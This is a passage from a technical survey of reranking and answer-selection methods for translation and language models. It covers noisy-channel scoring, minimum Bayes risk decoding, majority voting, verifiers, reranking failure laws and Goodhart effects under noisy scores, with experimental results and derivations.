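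| Scores used | *n* = 5 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 50 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
| Ensemble of direct models | 40.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Direct + channel | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Direct + language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Direct + channel + language model | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 |

At 100 candidates, the channel model alone adds 1.3 points and the language model alone adds 1.5, but together they add 4.0. Each seems to offset the other's weakness. A language model alone favours fluent sentences that may have drifted from the source, while a channel model alone can give good scores to clumsy sentences if the source is easy to recover from them. The combined score also benefits most from longer lists, gaining 2.4 points between 5 and 100 candidates. On test sentences not used for tuning, with 50 candidates, the improvement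 over the direct model ranged from 1.2 points for Chinese–English to 3.2 for German–English.

Yee and colleagues also used the combined score during the search, to decide which partial translations to keep. This approach, called online decoding, can reach translations that would never appear on the direct model's list. It scored 41.0 on the same German–English sentences with a beam of five, about the same as reranking five finished candidates (40.8) and well below reranking 100. It also takes a lot of computation. The direct model narrows the choice, usually to ten next words for each of five partial translations, but the channel model still has to score all 50 extensions at every step.

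Its result was probably modest because the channel model has to predict the whole source from a partial translation. To check this, the researchers reranked finished candidates but showed the scoring models only the first part of each one. The channel model's advantage grew markedly as they revealed more of the translation, so some of a reranker's benefit comes from seeing the complete sentence.

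### Outside familiar territory

Müller and colleagues wanted to know whether reverse scoring would still help when the text differed from the training data. Their medical German–English system scored 61.5 BLEU on medical text, but averaged 11.7 on software manuals, the Koran, legal texts and film subtitles. Noisy-channel scoring should catch translations that are at least partly fluent but fail to convey the source. In a manual check of 100 sentences per domain, these made up 35% of the translations outside medicine and 2% in medicine.

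In practice it caught few of them. The researchers used one model that could translate in both directions to compute both the direct and the channel score. Reranking 50 candidates raised BLEU from 61.4 to 62.7 on medical text, but only from 11.7 to 11.8 on average elsewhere. It did better in a second test with a German–Romansh system trained on legal texts and press releases, raising BLEU on blog posts from 19.6 to 21.4.

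Müller and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they tuned the weights on familiar text, but the best weights differed greatly between domains. Choosing them with knowledge of the new domain would have added another 0.5 to 1 point. Second, the candidates may have been too similar. The original system scored 1.1 BLEU on the Koran and 3.4 on the subtitles, so the candidate lists for those texts probably held few usable translations for any reranker to find. Unfamiliar text may also have distorted the direct and channel scores in the same way, since one model supplied both, but the study did not test this.

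### Seventy-two models, or five

A much larger set of scores can show which ones add new information. In *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking*, Setiawan (2023) reranked German–English translations with 72 models to produce better training data for a small translation system. The models included forward and reverse translation models, models that write from right to left, language models and several large public models. The system's first choices scored 58.8 BLEU and the oracle scored 67.5. Reranking with all 72 models reached 60.4, while using only the five with the largest tuned weights reached 60.3.

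The five were not the five best. Setiawan also measured how well each model did as the only reranker:

| Model kept | BLEU as the only reranker | Rank among the scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Large multilingual translation model | 59.6 | 1 |
| Forward model adapted to web text | 58.0 | 14 |
| Multilingual language model (mT0) | 57.8 | 19 |
| Reverse model, right to left, adapted to another type of text | 54.8 | 32 |
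| Reverse model, left to right | 54.7 | 50 |

Four of the five selected models would have made the output worse if used alone. The forward model that had generated many of the candidates ranked fifth individually but was not selected. Setiawan hypothesises that the strongest models were largely redundant and that the tuning favoured variety. A direct test would compare these five with the five that scored best individually.

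A small calculation shows why a weak score can be worth more than a strong one. Suppose that each score equals a candidate's true quality plus a random error, and that the generator's errors have a variance of 1. One possible reranker is just as accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the generator's. Averaging the two scores leaves an error variance of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, hardly an improvement. Another reranker is twice as noisy, with a variance of 2, but its errors are unrelated to the generator's. Giving the generator a weight of two thirds and this reranker one third leaves a variance of

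$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \cdot 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The worse reranker removes a third of the error variance and the better one only a twentieth, because a reranker's value depends on whether it misjudges different candidates than the generator does. IBM Model 1 was far cruder than the translation system it corrected, but its score fell sharply when a translation left out words.

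### Language models checking their own answers

The same condition holds for language models that check answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. One model solved each problem and another judged whether the solution was correct. The paper measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. This difference predicts how much a system gains by drawing answers until the checker accepts one.

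Checkers helped most when they came from a different model family than the generator, and least when a model checked its own answers. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted wrong answers more often and helped less when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues think this is partly because such models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from two older families. If so, a second check by the same model mostly repeats the first.

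A model could also accept many of its own mistakes because it is lenient with all answers, or because its mistakes are unusually convincing. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests these explanations on questions about medical images. The researchers collected wrong answers from six models and had every checker judge all of them without knowing which model wrote each one. After accounting for each checker's leniency and for how easily each model's errors passed, the researchers found that checkers were still consistently more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

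### An inverse reasoning model

Reverse scoring can provide a different signal from a closely related model. A reasoning model takes a question and generates reasoning, then an answer. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a copy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to generate the reasoning from the question and the answer. This inverse model scores each candidate by the average log probability of the candidate's reasoning, given the question and the candidate's answer. Reasoning that does not fit its answer should score low.

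Korman tested this on two tasks. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words. The generator wrote 32 answers to each question. Counting only questions with both right and wrong answers among the 32, the share for which each method picked a right one was:

| Selection method | Countdown | GSM8K |
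|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Generator's own probability | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |

On Countdown the improvement is large, and the inverse model's scores can be used to stop sampling early. Accepting the first answer that scored above a set threshold took about four draws per question on average and still succeeded 96.2% of the time. On GSM8K the difference from majority voting is within the noise.

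The overall GSM8K figure combines two opposite effects. On the 141 questions where wrong answers outnumbered right ones, the inverse model was right 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%, a gain of about 27 questions. On the other 331, the vote was almost always right and the inverse model was right 92.7% of the time, a loss of about 23. The inverse model made different errors from the vote, but on GSM8K it introduced nearly as many as it corrected.

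Korman points out that a Countdown answer is a complete expression, which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. Anyone can also easily check whether a Countdown expression reaches its target, so the task needs no learned reranker, and success on it is weak evidence of success on questions without such a check.

Reversing the direction was also not enough. When Korman trained the inverse model only to reproduce reasoning that had led to right answers, it tended to ignore the answer it was given, probably because the reasoning is so much longer. Korman had to add a second training goal, which penalised the model unless it gave reasoning that led to right answers a clearly higher probability than reasoning that led to wrong ones. The inverse model therefore learned from labelled mistakes as well as from the reverse direction, and the results do not show how much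 each contributed.

### False answers that fit the question

Other researchers have applied the original noisy-channel idea to language models more directly. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) describes using a reverse model to choose among several responses without human ratings. In *LEDOM* (2025), Yin, Cheng and colleagues trained a language model on 435 billion tokens of text in reverse order, so that it predicts each word from the words that follow. After further training on mathematics, the model scored each solution by how well it could predict the problem from that solution.

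Yin and colleagues used a combination of forward and reverse scores to choose among 64 solutions from the model QwenMath. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 80.8%, compared with 78.0% for greedy decoding and 73.9% for random choice. The method solved seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead of five. They did not compare it with majority voting.

Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that reverse scoring penalises false answers. It takes a true and a false answer that the forward model finds about equally probable, and assumes that the false one predicts the question less well. The conclusion follows immediately, so the proof depends on whether that assumption is correct. They support the assumption with case studies in mathematics. In one, a wrong solution to a problem about a file download left out the fact that the download had to restart. Omitting part of the problem makes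 the question harder to reconstruct from the solution, just as dropping a word from a translation makes the source sentence harder to reconstruct.

A false fact need not leave anything out. In the earlier example, the model named York instead of Glasgow as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. Applying Bayes' rule to both answers gives

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid \text{York})}{p(x \mid \text{Glasgow})} = \log \frac{p(\text{York} \mid x)}{p(\text{Glasgow} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(\text{York})}{p(\text{Glasgow})}.$$

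If the reverse model has learned the same false association as the generator, the first term on the right carries the mistake over unchanged. The second term only adjusts for how common each name is, which is unrelated to whether the answer is true. When the answer is a full sentence, such as "York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture", the reverse model can easily reconstruct the question whichever city the sentence names.

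*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest experimental evidence. Its method has a language model reconstruct the question from the answer several times, and flags the answer as false if the reconstructions differ too much from the original question. The paper reports AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Depending on the models, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.83 for questions about a book's author and publication year, 0.75 to 0.87 for film casts, and 0.95 to 1.00 for national capitals.

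The result for capitals may be weaker support for reverse scoring than it looks. A capital usually identifies its country, but measuring how similar the text of the answer was to the text of the question also gave an AUC of about 0.95 to 0.97, so many of the false answers were probably easy to recognise without any reconstruction. A plausible mistake would be harder to catch, since "Sydney" points to Australia as clearly as "Canberra" does. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not foolproof, and compare it to interrogating a person, who can sometimes repeat a false story consistently.

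A reverse model can help with factual questions if it contains facts that the generator lacks, but reversing the direction does not supply them. Yin and colleagues' reverse model answered 39% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 57% for a forward model of the same size trained on the same text. A reranker only has to score answers, not produce them, so the gap may overstate how much knowledge the reverse model lacks. Lu and colleagues found a similar limit with ordinary checkers, which helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. Checking an answer about whether York or Glasgow came first takes essentially the same knowledge as answering the question.

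## When is it better to choose the consensus?

The rerankers described so far score each candidate separately. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead compares the candidates with one another and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest.

### From expected utility to pairwise comparison

Suppose that *p*<sub>human</sub>(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a competent translator would write *y* as the translation of *x*. A utility function *u*(*h*, *y*) measures how good a candidate *h* is when *y* is the reference. The best candidate is then the one with the highest expected utility:

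$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{h \in C(x)} \sum_{y} p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)\, u(h, y).$$

Nobody knows *p*<sub>human</sub>, so MBR decoding uses the model's own probabilities, *p*(*y*|*x*). The sum still runs over every possible translation, so in practice the system draws *n* samples and takes an average:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{h \in C(x)} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(h, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim p(y \mid x).$$

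The samples serve as pseudo-references and usually also as the candidates. Drawing more samples brings each candidate's average utility closer to its expected utility under the model, but does not narrow the gap between the model and human translators.

In an invented example, a system samples four translations, and the utility is the number of words two sentences share, divided by the length of the longer one:

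| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train left at noon | – | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B: The train departed at noon | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| C: The train left at midday | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| D: I missed the train | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.40 |

All four sentences are different, so counting repeats would give a four-way tie, but A wins when the sentences are compared with each other. (Comparing each sentence with itself would add the same amount to every row.) Candidate D loses because it is unlike the others. The procedure never checked D against the source, so if most of the samples had been variants of D, a variant of D would have won.

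### From n-best lists to samples

In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), Kumar and Byrne adapted the method from speech recognition. They reranked the 1,000 best translations of each of 1,791 Chinese sentences, weighting each pseudo-reference by its probability. Using BLEU as the utility raised the BLEU score from 31.2 to 31.5. Using a word error rate that ignores word order lowered that error rate from 41.3% to 40.4%. In *Minimum Bayes risk decoding for BLEU* (2007), Ehling and Ney reported gains of 0.2 to 1.1 BLEU points on four tasks.

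Kumar and Byrne also showed that the ordinary rule of returning the most probable translation is a special case of MBR. If the utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of *h* is *p*(*h*|*x*). This utility is harsh because it gives a near-perfect translation a 0, the same score as nonsense.

Eikema and Aziz argued that choosing the most probable translation suits neural models badly, because they spread probability so thinly that this translation is often unrepresentative. For Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, the beam search output appeared among 1,000 samples less than 9% of the time. The empty string, often the most probable output, appeared in the samples for 7% to 29% of held-out sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once. If it is one of 1,000 different samples, counting cannot separate it from the other 999, but almost any measure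 of similarity to the other samples ranks it near the bottom.

The experiments used only 30 samples per sentence for MBR, with METEOR, a metric based on matching words, as the utility. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, MBR averaged 26.0 METEOR points, compared with 24.3 for beam search. Between English and German, where the model was much stronger, MBR scored 34.4 and beam search 37.1. A perfect reranker would have reached 38.3 from the same 30 samples, so the samples included better translations than the ones MBR chose.

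### What human judges preferred

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, replaced word matching with learned metrics and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. Professional translators marked the errors in the output, counting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The average error scores, where lower is better, were:

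| Method | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF (matching character sequences) | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi (similarity of word representations) | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | 1.661 | 0.272 |
| Human translation | 0.388 | 0.447 |

BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, did best in both directions, though its advantage over beam search was statistically significant only for English–German. The German–English human translation contained critical errors. The translations BLEURT selected were much less probable under the model than those from beam search. For English–German, the translations selected with BLEURT version 0.2 had an average log probability of −24.4 and a BLEU score of 25.4, compared with −11.5 and 34.3 for beam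 search.

Whether choosing the consensus helped depended on the quality of the model. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German experiment with a large model, MBR raised human ratings from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6. When they repeated the experiment with a model a quarter of the size, MBR lowered ratings from 4.31 to 3.55. BLEURT scores rose in both cases, an example of the metric bias that a later section examines.

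Using quality estimation to choose from the large model's samples gave ratings of 4.05 and 3.44 for two metrics. Some of the chosen samples were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR guards against this because it penalises a sample that differs from the rest, even if the metric would have scored it highly on its own.

Comparing 1,000 samples with one another takes about a million BLEURT computations per sentence, but the candidates can be compared with far fewer pseudo-references. With 1,000 candidates and only five pseudo-references, English–German BLEURT scores were still well above those of beam search.

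### Which errors does the comparison remove?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can reject a bad translation that is probable but unlike the other probable translations. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) tested this by corrupting the training data so that some of the "translations" were copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, around half of the beam search outputs were copies. MBR reduced this to below 10%. It also reduced hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source, when a system trained on medical text translated four other kinds of text. It beat beam search on two of the four.

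On familiar text, MBR approached the quality of beam search but did not exceed it, and it inherited biases from the utility. For Danish–Esperanto, the reference translations averaged 11.9 words or word pieces. MBR selected translations averaging 12.5 with a version of chrF that rewards completeness, and 10.6 with one that penalises unnecessary material. MBR also overused common words, though less than beam search did. Rare words appear in few samples, so a candidate that contains one matches few of the others.

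Metrics can also miss factual errors. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found more errors in names and numbers when MBR used COMET, because the metric was not sensitive enough to them. If two translations differ only in a date, such a metric scores them as near-perfect matches, so each counts as support for the other.

### Why varied evidence helps

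Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, explain the value of variety with an identity from the theory of combining predictors. Let *q* be the quality that humans would assign to a candidate, *u<sub>j</sub>* its score against pseudo-reference *j*, and *ū* the average of those scores. Then

$$(q - \bar{u})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(q - u_j)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(\bar{u} - u_j)^2.$$

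The left side is the error of the consensus score. The first term on the right is the average error of the individual scores. The second term, which measures how much those scores vary, reduces the total. Suppose the true quality is 0.8. If two pseudo-references give scores of 0.6 and 1.0, each is wrong by 0.2, but their average is exactly right. If both give 0.6, each is still wrong by 0.2, and so is their average.

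Poor pseudo-references can add variety, but they also increase the first term. In experiments on translation, summarisation and image captioning, unrestricted sampling usually had the largest individual errors, yet it sometimes gave the best results because its scores varied most. Kamigaito and colleagues also varied the metric by training eight versions of it from different random starting points. With 64 samples, this raised the English–German COMET score only from 85.9 to 86.1. The eight versions were trained on the same data, so they probably share most of their mistakes.

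Source-based MBR varies the source sentence instead. In *Unveiling the Power of Source* (2025), Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues generated 16 paraphrases of each source sentence, used a quality estimation model to score every candidate translation against the original and each paraphrase, and chose the candidate with the highest average score. Without the paraphrases, this is ordinary quality estimation reranking.

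For English–German, with 400 candidates from a conventional translation model, the score on the learned metric XCOMET rose from 86.48 with one wording of the source to 86.73 with 17. Standard MBR scored 85.74. The gap was smaller with 128 candidates from a large language model, where standard MBR scored 89.19 and the method using paraphrases scored 89.47. Lyu and colleagues think the quality estimation model relies too heavily on the exact wording of the source, and that averaging over paraphrases corrects for this. The gains are small, the method is slow, and without human evaluation they cannot rule out that it chose translations that score better on the metrics without being better. Averaging also would not remove a mistake that the quality estimation model makes for every wording.

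### Majority voting as MBR

Self-consistency is a common way to choose among a language model's answers. It samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with the utility

$$u(y, y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{ans}(y) = \operatorname{ans}(y') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where ans(*y*) is the final answer in output *y*. Averaged over the samples, the utility of an output is the share of samples that give its answer, so the highest score goes to the most common answer.

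Voting by exact match works better for final answers than for whole translations, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the vote adds up their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early large language model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school math problems in GSM8K.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It answers Sydney five times, Canberra four times and Melbourne once, so their scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The vote selects Sydney, even though the correct answer, Canberra, was among the samples.

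If those shares are the model's true probabilities, Canberra would win outright in about 30% of repeated ten-sample votes. That falls to about 13% with 100 samples and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. A larger vote is more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, which here is the wrong city.

If the six wrong answers had named six different cities, Canberra would have won with the same four votes. Voting filters out errors that vary between samples, but not errors that many samples share. With enough samples, the right answer wins whenever it is more probable than the most common wrong answer, even if the model is usually wrong.

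The same limit applies to averaged scores. If *n* scores have errors of variance 1 and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the error variance of their average is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

More samples shrink the second term towards zero and leave *ρ* unchanged. With a correlation of 0.5, ten samples reduce the variance from 1 to 0.55, and no number of samples can bring it below 0.5.

Kamigaito and colleagues prove that adding samples cannot reduce the information about the best candidate, provided the samples are independent of one another given the best candidate. They consider this condition natural when a system draws its samples separately. But separate draws from one model are not independent evidence about the world. Even if we know that Australia's capital is Canberra, seeing the model answer "Sydney" once makes it more likely that its next answer will also be "Sydney".

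### When are errors of fact shared?

A slip in a long calculation can happen at many steps and lead to many different numbers, so such errors should scatter. A false association, such as the one between a country and its largest city, pulls every sample towards the same answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *m* samples are wrong and *m<sub>a</sub>* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the collision index is

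$$\sum_{a} \frac{m_a (m_a - 1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

In the Australian example, *m* is 6 and the index is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or 0.67. If all six wrong answers were different, the index would be zero.

Althoubi drew eight samples per question from Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning | If wrong options were equally likely |
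|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, free answers | 0.38 | 0.51 | – |
| AIME, free answers | 0.14 | 0.26 | – |
| AMC, free answers | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The first three sets test mathematics, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. On all five, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model used reasoning, and the same held for a model four times larger. On both multiple-choice sets, wrong answers also matched far more often than evenly spread guesses would.

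The comparison between mathematics and the other subjects is less clear, because wrong answers are more likely to match when they come from a fixed set of options. Some of the agreement also comes from the order of the options. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%.

Voting was no less useful overall with reasoning, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which the model was usually wrong. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Giving more weight to confident answers, which a later section discusses, did not reliably improve on a plain vote.

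Agreement among samples is weak evidence of truth when they share errors. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. However, the samples came from students' separate runs, and the exact model versions are unknown. In the extreme case, all 15 samples match the greedy answer in meaning and all are wrong, so a vote cannot choose a correct answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. Such errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

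Voting can therefore lower accuracy on individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample for two small models. Althoubi reports that voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Voting may still not have lowered overall accuracy, because its gains on some questions can be larger than its losses on others. A large vote can lose at most ten percentage points on a question that a model gets right 10% of the time, but it can gain 40 on one that the model gets right 60% of the time.

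Polling different models should produce more varied errors, but models can share misconceptions too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, probably partly because weak models got the same vote as strong ones. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of all questions the vote chose a wrong answer even though at least one model had the right one.

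## What happens to a reranker's errors as the list grows?

Each extra candidate gives a reranker another chance to find a good output or pick a bad one. As the list grows, the failure rate can fall towards zero, level off or start to rise, depending on the kind of mistakes the reranker makes. In *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024) derive formulas linking the failure rate to the length of the list. They compare a generator and a reranker to a noisy communication channel, where the sender transmits a message several times and the receiver keeps the copy that seems most reliable.

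### Between a random and a perfect reranker

Suppose each candidate is unacceptable with probability *ε*, independently of the others. A perfect reranker fails only when all *N* candidates are unacceptable, which happens with probability *ε<sup>N</sup>*. A reranker that picks at random fails with probability *ε*, however long the list is. With *ε* = 0.3 and five candidates, the perfect reranker fails 0.24% of the time and the random one 30%.

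To describe the rerankers in between, Farinhas and colleagues use the probability *η<sub>j</sub>* that the reranker returns the candidate that is truly *j*th best. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, this probability shrinks by a constant factor *q* = *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup> from each place to the next:

$$\eta_j = \frac{q^{\,j-1}(1-q)}{1-q^N}.$$

The reranker is perfect when *q* is 0 and nearly random when *q* is close to 1. With *q* = 0.5 and five candidates, it returns the best candidate 52% of the time, the second best 26%, and the worst 3%.

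If *K* of the candidates are unacceptable, they fill the last *K* places in the true ranking, and adding up the *η<sub>j</sub>* for those places gives the probability of failure for that list. Averaging over *K* then gives

$$P_{\text{fail}}(N) = \frac{[\,q(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,]^N - q^N}{1-q^N}.$$

For *ε* = 0.3, *q* = 0.5 and *N* = 5, the failure rate is (0.65<sup>5</sup> − 0.5<sup>5</sup>)/(1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>), or about 8.8%. For longer lists it approaches 0.65<sup>*N*</sup>, which is the failure rate of a perfect reranker with a generator that fails 65% of the time instead of 30%. The imperfect reranker's failure rate therefore still falls exponentially as the list grows.

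Under the Mallows model, a reranker with *q* = 0.5 returns the best candidate half the time even when there are 1,000 candidates, which is generous. Farinhas and colleagues give a counterexample in which the probability of selection falls linearly with rank, with *η<sub>j</sub>* proportional to *N* − *j* + 1. The best candidate is then *N* times as likely to be chosen as the worst, so the reranker is clearly better than random. In a long list, however, it does no better than drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. That method fails whenever both are unacceptable, so the failure rate levels off near *ε*<sup>2</sup>, here 9%. The exact value is *ε*<sup>2</sup> + 2*ε*(1 − *ε*)/(*N* + 1).

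| Candidates | Random | Straight-line | Mallows, *q* = 0.5 | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 16% | 8.8% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 30% | 12.8% | 1.2% | 0.0006% |
| 50 | 30% | 9.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A reranker's failure rate falls to zero only if its choice stays close to the top of the ranking as the list grows. In translation experiments by Farinhas and colleagues, the best-fitting model was weaker than the Mallows model. For quality estimation reranking, the probability of selecting the *j*-th ranked candidate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*j*, so candidates far down the ranking still had a real chance of being chosen. Farinhas and colleagues prove that the failure rate still tends to zero in this family of models, but more slowly than under Mallows.

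### Candidates that fail together

Real candidates are not independent. If one sample for a difficult sentence is bad, the others probably are too. Farinhas and colleagues therefore give each input its own failure rate *τ*, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. A perfect reranker then fails with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau^N] = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\alpha+i-1}{\alpha+\beta+i-1},$$

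which shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−*β*</sup>. This is the same slow power law that governs coverage under repeated sampling.

The researchers fitted the model to translations of English texts about COVID-19 into Portuguese, Spanish and Russian, with 50 samples per sentence, and obtained *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.46. With these values, a single candidate fails with probability 0.1/0.56, or about 18%. A perfect reranker fails about 8% of the time with five candidates, 6% with ten and 3% with 50. Halving its failure rate takes about 4.5 times as many candidates. If the candidates were independent, five would reduce the rate to about 0.02%.

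The fitted distribution implies that about 55% of sentences fail less than 1% of the time, while about 2% fail more than 99% of the time. Progress is so slow because a few samples are enough for most sentences, and nearly all the remaining failures come from sentences that the generator can hardly translate.

Farinhas and colleagues based these percentages on an automatic metric, COMET-22, and counted a translation as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85. Their perfect reranker picked the candidate with the highest COMET-22 score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding failed less often than quality estimation reranking by this measure, but it also used COMET-22 to compare candidates, which may have given it an advantage.

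They also prove that if a reranker's failure rate tends to zero as a list of independent candidates grows, it does so with dependent candidates too. The proof excludes inputs on which the generator always fails, where no reranker can help.

### When the reranker prefers one kind of error

The most important assumption is that a candidate's chance of selection depends only on its true rank. This rules out favouring a bad candidate because of the particular way it is bad, which many real scorers do.

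Suppose that 70% of a generator's answers are right, 29% are ordinary mistakes, and 1% are mistakes of a kind that the reranker scores above everything else. Otherwise, the reranker is perfect. It fails if the list contains one of the attractive mistakes or nothing but ordinary ones:

$$P_{\text{fail}}(N) = 1 - 0.99^N + 0.29^N.$$

The failure rate falls from 30% with one candidate to 4.6% with four. It then rises to 10% with ten candidates and 63% with 100, and approaches 100% as the list grows further. The rate rises because a longer list is more likely to contain the rare mistake, even though the generator is no worse than before.

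The drift into Chinese that Tan and colleagues found in English–Icelandic translation is a case like this. For a sentence about the oversight of jails, the quality estimation score of the chosen translation was 0.30 with one candidate, 0.36 with 16 and 0.41 with 256. With 1,024 candidates, the score jumped to 0.80, but the chosen translation was almost entirely in Chinese.

A reranker used to select truthful answers runs the same risk if it gives a high score to some plausible falsehood. A test with five or ten candidates may not reveal the problem, because the falsehood may be too rare to appear in such short lists.

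### Selecting on a noisy score

A reranker's score can also be wrong in no particular direction. Suppose the score equals a candidate's quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2.

The highest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the highest score averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The chosen candidate's expected quality is therefore 1.77, compared with 2.51 for the truly best candidate.

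| Candidates | Expected score of the chosen one | Its expected quality | Expected quality of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The reranker's score overstates the gain by a factor of two, and the gap between score and quality widens as the list grows. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens because the candidate with the highest score probably had an error in its favor. If the errors are normally distributed, a longer list still always raises the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate, though by less and less.

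Heavy-tailed errors can change that. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it is weak evidence of quality. If the error is independent of quality, the chosen candidate ends up about as good as a random one.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested this by simulation, with lists of up to 65,536 candidates. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. With normal errors, the chosen candidate's quality rose steadily as the list grew. In six other simulations, both quality and error had heavy tails, following either a lognormal or Student's *t* distribution. In five of these, quality rose at first, then began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates.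 With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never improved quality significantly.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly as the measure rises if the difference between them is normally distributed. If the difference follows a power law, however, the correlation can become negative, and further optimisation then does harm.

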